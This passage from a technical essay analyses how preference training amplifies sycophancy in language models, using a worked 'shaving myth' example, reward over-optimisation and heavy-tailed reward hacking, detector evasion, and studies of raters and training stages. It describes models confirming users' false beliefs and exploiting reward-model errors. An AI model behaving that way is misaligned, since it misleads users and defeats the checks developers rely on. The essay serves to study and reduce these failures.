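The sign of the average gap reliably predicts whether training raises or lowers agreement only when optimisation pressure is weak. In the previous section's example, one in five agreeing answers also gave dangerous shaving advice, and their very low scores pulled the average gap down to −0.11. Light training therefore reduces agreement. Once β exceeds about 0.12, agreement starts to rise, because the dangerous answers already have almost no weight and the ordinary agreeing answers continue to gain it. Agreement is 39% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 4. Training removes the dangerous advice, but the model still politely confirms the myth.

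Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite reversal, in which a few corrections score exceptionally well. Suppose that agreeing answers all score 0.60 and corrections score 0, except for one correction in a hundred that scores 4, perhaps because it explains the blunt ends unusually clearly. Agreeing answers still score 0.56 higher on average. Agreement rises to about 35% at β = 0.5, returns to 30% near β = 1.15, and falls to 4% at β = 2. By β = 4 the model gives the exceptional correction nearly every time.

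The same arithmetic can favour answers that agree with the myth. If raters are split and one agreeing answer in a hundred scores 4, the average gap is −0.11, but at β = 4 almost every answer agrees. A score of 4 implies that raters would choose the answer over an ordinary correction 98% of the time, so it is more likely to be a reward model error than a real judgment by raters.

Reversals don't require such odd answers. For scores that follow bell curves, the log-odds of agreement change by

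β × gap + β² × (difference in variance) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the pressure. If the split raters' gap is −0.15 and the variance of the scores is 1.1 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, training leaves agreement below its starting level until β = 3 and above it afterwards. At β = 4 agreement is 34%, where the simple calculation gave 19%. These variances correspond to a 5% difference in standard deviation, which few developers would notice. To detect its effect, they would have to compare the high scores in each group as well as the averages, at the pressure they intend to use.

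The extreme case is a *heavy-tailed* reward, in which the probability of a score falls so slowly as the score grows that the average of e^(β × reward) is infinite for every β above zero. The formula for the trained policy then no longer gives an answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach any average reward while staying as close to the base policy as one likes, by very occasionally giving an answer with an extreme score. If the extreme scores are errors, the KL penalty does not stop the model from getting a huge reward while being no more useful than before.

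Tests of two public reward models found scores consistent with light tails. A search was also made for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. A policy that produced the most overrated sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy, about twenty times that of best-of-4 selection, and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is some reassurance about extreme errors, at least for those models.

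Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit, provided quality itself is unbounded and light-tailed. This is no reassurance about shared beliefs, because the result requires independence, which they say seems to fail in practice. Independence fails completely for the shaving claim, where the reward's errors favour exactly the wrong answers.

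### The smallest correction that stops amplification

If training increases agreement with false claims, a developer could subtract something from the score of agreeing answers. Theorem 6 gives the smallest adequate amount. Shapira and colleagues consider all the policies that agree with the user's false view no more often than the base policy does, and look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Exactly one policy meets this description. Developers would get it by running the same training with a penalty on every agreeing answer of

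λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative

In the running example, M₁/M₀ is e^(0.60β), so the penalty is 0.60 at every β. Agreeing answers and corrections then score the same, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so training still favours the clearer and better written ones. If the raters are split, the formula gives a penalty of zero, and ordinary training reduces agreement to 19%, as it would without the penalty.

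When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the optimisation strength, β. In the example with dangerous shaving advice, it is zero for very light training, 0.39 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 4. A developer who calibrated the penalty at one strength and trained at another would therefore apply the wrong one. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average.

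The correction requires detecting, during training, whether an answer agrees with the user. A developer could ask another language model, train a small classifier, or read the information from the model's internal activations. All of these methods make mistakes, since agreement can be implicit or depend on what an answer mentions, and training against a detector tends to favour the answers it misjudges. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps those that never endorse the myth but recommend a razor for a thicker beard. The missed answers keep their advantage of 0.60. At β = 1 this has little effect, and agreement is about 32%. At β = 4 agreement is 46%, and more than half of it comes from answers of the kind the detector misses.

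The formula also applies the penalty only where the user's view is false, so somebody has to know which views are false. For arithmetic or well-documented facts, a developer may have an answer key, but could then reward the right answer directly. For claims that neither raters nor developers can check, developers would have to penalise agreement whether the claim was true or false. In section 9, a reward model that couldn't tell true claims from false gave agreement an advantage of 0.85 on every claim. A blanket penalty of 0.85 would remove that advantage from the 700 true claims as well as the 300 false ones.

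Even a perfect detector only restores the base policy's rate of agreement, so the trained model would still tell three users in ten that shaving thickens hair.

### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Researchers had measured a related problem before anyone applied it to agreement. A reward model imitates its raters imperfectly, so enough optimisation against it will find answers it overrates. Gao and colleagues studied this without paying for human labels, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimised a language model against those smaller models. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

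The large model's score followed d × (a − b × d) under best-of-N selection and d × (a − b × ln d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b depend on the size of the small reward model and on how much data it had. Under the first formula, the score returns to its starting level when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed that formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed it with 60,000. In their setting, a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and didn't improve the trade-off between score and divergence.

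Later work finds the same rise and fall elsewhere. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems first improved and then declined as standard best-of-N selection chose from more answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the decline is inevitable and proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more abstract version of the argument, giving conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective leads to catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

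Sycophancy can arise even when the reward model has no error to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes sycophancy as exploiting the reward model's difficulty in telling real helpfulness from agreement. That can happen, but in the running example the reward model reproduces the raters' 64.6% exactly, and the answers still move steadily towards what the raters prefer as β rises from 0 to 8. Anyone who repeated the 2022 experiment with these raters as the standard would see improvement all the way, with no peak to indicate a problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a mismatch between labels and what people really want is a further source of over-optimisation that their setting doesn't capture.

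The mismatch can stay hidden even when a developer measures the truth. Return to the 1,000 claims from section 2, each of which raters believe at 70%. Suppose a user states every claim, a base policy with no knowledge agrees half the time, and the reward model fits the raters' preferences claim by claim. The gap is 0.96 when the claim is true and 0.60 when it is false:

| Pressure β | Right on true claims | Right on false claims | Right overall |
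|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 35% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 23% | 68% |
| 4 | 98% | 8% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises by 21 points and then falls by only one, so a developer watching that column would be pleased with β = 4, even though the model then corrects a false claim only one time in twelve. At β = 1 the model is exactly as accurate as one noisy rater, and with unlimited optimisation pressure it matches the very large pool in section 8. Like pooling, optimisation removes the noise from the raters' judgments but leaves their shared belief.

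The usual remedies for over-optimisation target errors in the reward model, so they do little to reduce the effect of a belief that raters share. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the score of unusual answers, where the reward model is least reliable. This would help with the one answer in a hundred that scored 4, but not with an ordinary agreeing answer, which the base policy gives 30% of the time.

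Collecting fresh labels during training also reduces over-optimisation in the analysis by Gao and colleagues. But if the new raters share the old belief, each round adds the same gap of 0.60 to the log-odds. Four rounds at β = 1, each starting from the previous round's model, give the same 83% as one round at β = 4.

### Limited labels and inexact training

The theorems assume unlimited labels and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues say that these assumptions hold only approximately in deployed systems, and that over-optimisation could alter the predicted effects.

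Having few labels matters most when the true gap is small. With 100 labels, the split raters' estimated gap will have the wrong sign a little more than one time in five. This error has a fairly small effect on training at β = 4. If the estimate were +0.05 instead of −0.15, agreement would rise from 19% to 34%. With best-of-4 selection and no overlap, it would rise from 0.8% to 76%. The model would then usually agree on that question because of a small sampling error, and users who ask it would have no sign that the labels were nearly balanced.

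Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the benefit of training depends on the number of labels. They model answers as having normally distributed true rewards, and prove that the possible gain is at most proportional to

√(the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain divergence, the labels contain no more information to exploit, and optimising further only risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M.

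They varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. The best achievable gain fitted growth with √(ln M) far better than growth with M or √M. For the smallest reward model, they couldn't tell whether the gain grew with √(ln M) or ln M, so the secure finding is that the returns diminish fast. If the gain were simply proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

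As in the 2022 experiments, training here increases approval from whoever supplied the labels. With more labels from raters who believe the shaving myth, a developer could train harder without over-optimising, and the model would repeat the myth more reliably.

Inexact training has less predictable effects. The exact solution adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one question affects its answers to others. If it learns the general advantage of 0.85 for agreement, then at β = 4 its agreement on the shaving claim rises from 30% to 93%, ten points higher than the raters' labels on that claim alone would produce.

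## What has been measured in human raters, reward models and language models

The figures for the shaving claim use assumed values for the rater's belief, the check and the base policy. Separate studies, with different people and questions, have measured something close to each link between a rater's belief and a model's answers, but none followed one belief from a rater to a trained model.

### Judges who gave a verdict before hearing the AI

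The closest measurement of a rater's prior comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The study screened 650 people for their views on COVID-19 and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. Each judge read a claim that experts had checked against journal articles, said whether it was true, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In half of the sessions, the judge then questioned a single GPT-4o "consultant" for three rounds, and the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. In the other half, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In both formats, the judge then gave a final verdict.

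The reported accuracy figures imply that judges finished on the consultant's side in 86% of the 225 sessions where it argued for their first verdict, and in 60% of the 223 where it argued against. The noisy Bayesian model would produce these rates if judges were 67% sure of their first verdict and treated the consultant's case as a check that was right 75% of the time. This estimate is crude because it assumes all judges were equally sure. But their first verdicts were right 61% of the time and the consultant was right 49% of the time, so the judges trusted the consultant far more than it deserved.

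Judges switched to the consultant's side in 133 sessions, and in 71 of those they gave up a correct answer. If judges had ignored the consultant, they would have been right 61.4% of the time instead of 60.0%. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from the argument in section 2 when a belief is more reliable than the check.

Debate is more like a rater's task, because the judge sees a case for each side. Judges kept their first verdict in about 74% of debates, while the noisy rater with a 70% belief would pick the belief-consistent answer in 70% of comparisons. Of the judges' 117 switches, about 74 were from a wrong answer to a right one, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven percentage points.

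A rater with two minutes may do worse than these judges, who spent about 11 minutes on each claim. The judges also decided whether a claim was true, which isn't quite the same as choosing the better answer, and people may stick to a verdict because they have already recorded it. Their confidence was also poor after hearing the consultant, with an average squared penalty of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%. After a debate, the penalty was 0.231.

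A stated belief is a noisy measurement. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people rated a belief, read an AI response and rated the belief again. They switched to the AI's opposing view in 21.0% of cases, but in 19.3% they moved against the AI, for example by abandoning a view it had just supported. If stated beliefs shift that easily, a study that compares them with labels will tend to underestimate how much belief affects the labels.

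### When the rater is also the user

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people for their opinions on three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Each person then discussed the questions with a chatbot running GPT-5.4-mini and rated it. Some got a version instructed to put accuracy above agreement, some got one of two versions instructed to be agreeable, and the rest got the model without added instructions.

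In separate tests, the version told to be accurate was right 81.9% of the time when a simulated user kept challenging it, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. Participants still rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the unmodified model.

The agreeable versions didn't score significantly higher than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Approval may therefore level off, with users penalising disagreement but rewarding extra flattery only slightly. With roughly fifty people per version, though, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also can't establish that people penalised the accurate version for contradicting their beliefs, because that version's instructions changed its manner as well as its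 conclusions.

### What preference labels reveal

The main analysis of the labels themselves is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, one of the three datasets in section 9. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

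No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. Six points corresponds to log-odds of about 0.24, compared with 0.60 in the shaving example. By the formula in section 10, a reward gap of 0.24 would raise agreement from 30% to 53% at β = 4, whereas a gap of 0.60 would raise it to 83%. The true effect may be larger, because the regression's statistical prior pulls every estimate towards zero.

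This feature records the user's belief, not the rater's, so the regression can't separate support for the user from self-agreement.

They also ran an experiment that depended more on the raters' own judgment. They collected 266 misconceptions and paired a persuasive answer endorsing each misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. The workers weren't the users who held the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

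The noisy Bayesian model predicts this pattern if people tend to believe the same misconceptions that seemed plausible to Claude 2. But the pattern would also appear if the harder misconceptions were more difficult to check. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking each worker beforehand how likely the claim was. The false answers were unusually persuasive, because a reward model had picked each one as the best of 4,096.

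There is some indirect evidence that who labels the data matters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a growing body of work showing that annotators' identities, beliefs and cultural backgrounds affect the labels they give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent raters therefore do more than add noise that averages out, but this doesn't show that their beliefs caused the difference.

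The evidence is weakest for the link between a rater's own belief and their preference label. Rahman and colleagues recorded beliefs but not preference labels, and Sharma and colleagues had labels but not raters' beliefs. None of these studies uses a public preference dataset that records what raters thought of a claim before they judged the answers, though one may exist. If the effect is as large as in the running example, where believers pick the false answer 64.6% of the time and doubters 27.7%, about 25 labels from each group would usually be enough to detect it.

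### How reward models score agreement

Reward models are easier to study, because anyone can score answers with a public one. Shapira and colleagues added pressure from a user to factual questions from a benchmark released by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

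The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model.

The experiment had no human labels for the same answers, so it can't show whether the positive gaps came from raters' preferences or from errors in the reward model. If misconceptions shared by raters were the main cause, positive gaps should be more common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, than on ordinary trivia. The rates were similar across the benchmarks, which counts slightly against that explanation, although the users' wrong suggestions may not always have been the popular ones. The theorems also average over answers that the base policy gives on its own, and a model told to agree, as in this experiment, may write quite different ones.

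Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a polished answer endorsing a misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time, but the brief correction gave no explanation, so the preference may reflect detail as much as agreement. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

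### What happens when developers optimise

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They measured the gap on one model's answers, then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This is partly expected, because the gap and the selection both depend on a reward model's scores. But extreme scores can reverse the direction that the average predicts (section 10), and in this test they didn't do so often enough to change the overall result.

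The model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, than before. This is a little surprising if most prompts had a negative gap. Agreement may have risen a lot on the minority with a positive gap and fallen only slightly on the rest, or the model may have learned to agree from other prompts in training. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

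Sharma and colleagues found mixed results. They applied best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, to an earlier Claude model trained only to be helpful. Selection made the model less likely to change its answer to fit a user's suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model being trained became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them.

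The same reward model reduced one form of sycophancy under selection and increased it under training. This is consistent with the formulas in section 10, because the starting models and prompts were different and real training affects many prompts at once. A developer who had tested only best-of-N selection would have wrongly predicted that training would reduce sycophancy for the poems.

When Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the same reward model selected answers that were less sycophantic. This suggests the model could already distinguish many of the truthful answers but gave too little weight to truth.

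In a harder test, the model was told to be sycophantic and gave 4,096 answers to each misconception. For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, even a selector that always preferred truthful answers picked a false one, which implies that none of the 4,096 was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model picked a false answer for about three quarters, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions it picked a false answer even though a truthful one was available.

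### Agreement before preference training

If a model agrees with users before it is trained on human labels, the labels can't explain that agreement. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies in which users stated their opinions on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked the models to choose a side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Shapira and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that sycophancy grows with model size.

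Later results conflicted. Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters, and it increased with model size and instruction tuning. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the AI-research part of the test on OpenAI's models, the pretrained ones showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed with users.

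When a pretrained model agrees with the views stated in a prompt, it may be predicting what the writer would say next rather than being sycophantic. It has learned to continue text, and someone who describes their conservative beliefs will probably go on to give a conservative answer.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three families of open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. After pretraining, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and then preference training. Yang and colleagues gave each version three tests. The first measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user argued against it. The second used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, where 50% means no tendency to agree. The third measured how often the model validated users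 or accepted their assumptions when giving social advice. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
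| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. One of the largest late increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion questions, came after preference training, when its developers rewarded answers that a program could verify and didn't use raters' preferences.

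Percentage points understate changes in models that already agree most of the time. Tülu 3's agreement rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, which is slightly more than the shaving raters' labels add at β = 1. But preference training reduced Tülu 3's log-odds by 0.23 on the test of abandoning correct answers, so the direction of the effect depends on which behaviour a test measures.

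Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing with users, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a similar degree on average, but there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning sets.

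The comparison of volume is less persuasive than it looks because preference training learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers activated the direction more strongly in all three families. This supports the view that preference labels favour agreement, although this bias had little consistent effect on behaviour.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models before preference training, because frontier models that had already been through such training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure how large this effect was. Some developers get their preference labels from AI judges, and changes during preference training on those labels don't show what human raters reward. The models in the study were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

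Even if preference labels don't make a model more agreeable, they may fail to correct its existing tendency to agree. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model agreeing with a false claim 80% of the time. If raters are split, the reward gap of −0.15 would reduce this only to 77% at β = 1 and to 69% at β = 4. Sharma and colleagues similarly found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Training should have removed it if the reward model had strongly discouraged it, but the sycophancy remained.

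### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues explain much of the dispute by distinguishing a shift towards a suggested answer from a switch to it. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence claiming that a wrong option was correct. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one, and how far the sentence reduced that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. Similarly, a rater gives up a prior belief only if the evidence from checking the answer is at least as strong as that belief.

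The pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. In ranking the speakers and wordings, the released versions agreed with their pretrained versions in 196 of 200 comparisons. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a claim from a reliable source is evidence (section 3). But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

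The models' tendency to give way to users in conversation developed later in training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The fine-tuned and released models abandoned theirs more often, and did so more than half the time on the questions they had been least sure about. If the user instead suggested a different answer, these models switched to it 61–100% of the time. The tendency to give way was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same developers as OLMo 3.

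This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time. But Yang and colleagues' simulated users gave increasingly elaborate arguments, including citations, while Yao and colleagues' users objected without giving an argument. Both studies find that models give in to users' objections before preference training begins. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Camila Blank and colleagues in which the behaviour grew mainly during preference training, so the stage at which it grows most may depend on how developers train the model.

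Counting changed answers can hide an increase in deference. Suppose a pretrained model's answer leads the alternative by 1 in log-odds, and a user's suggestion reduces that lead by 1.2, so the model changes its answer. After further training, the lead is 5 and the same suggestion reduces it by 3. The model now gives the user's claim two and a half times as much weight but keeps its answer, so a benchmark that counts changes would score it as less sycophantic. Yao and colleagues found that training after the pretrained stage made leads two to twenty times as large, with little matching gain in accuracy on most of their tests. Larger leads make a model less likely to change its answer, whether the user is misleading it or correcting a mistake.
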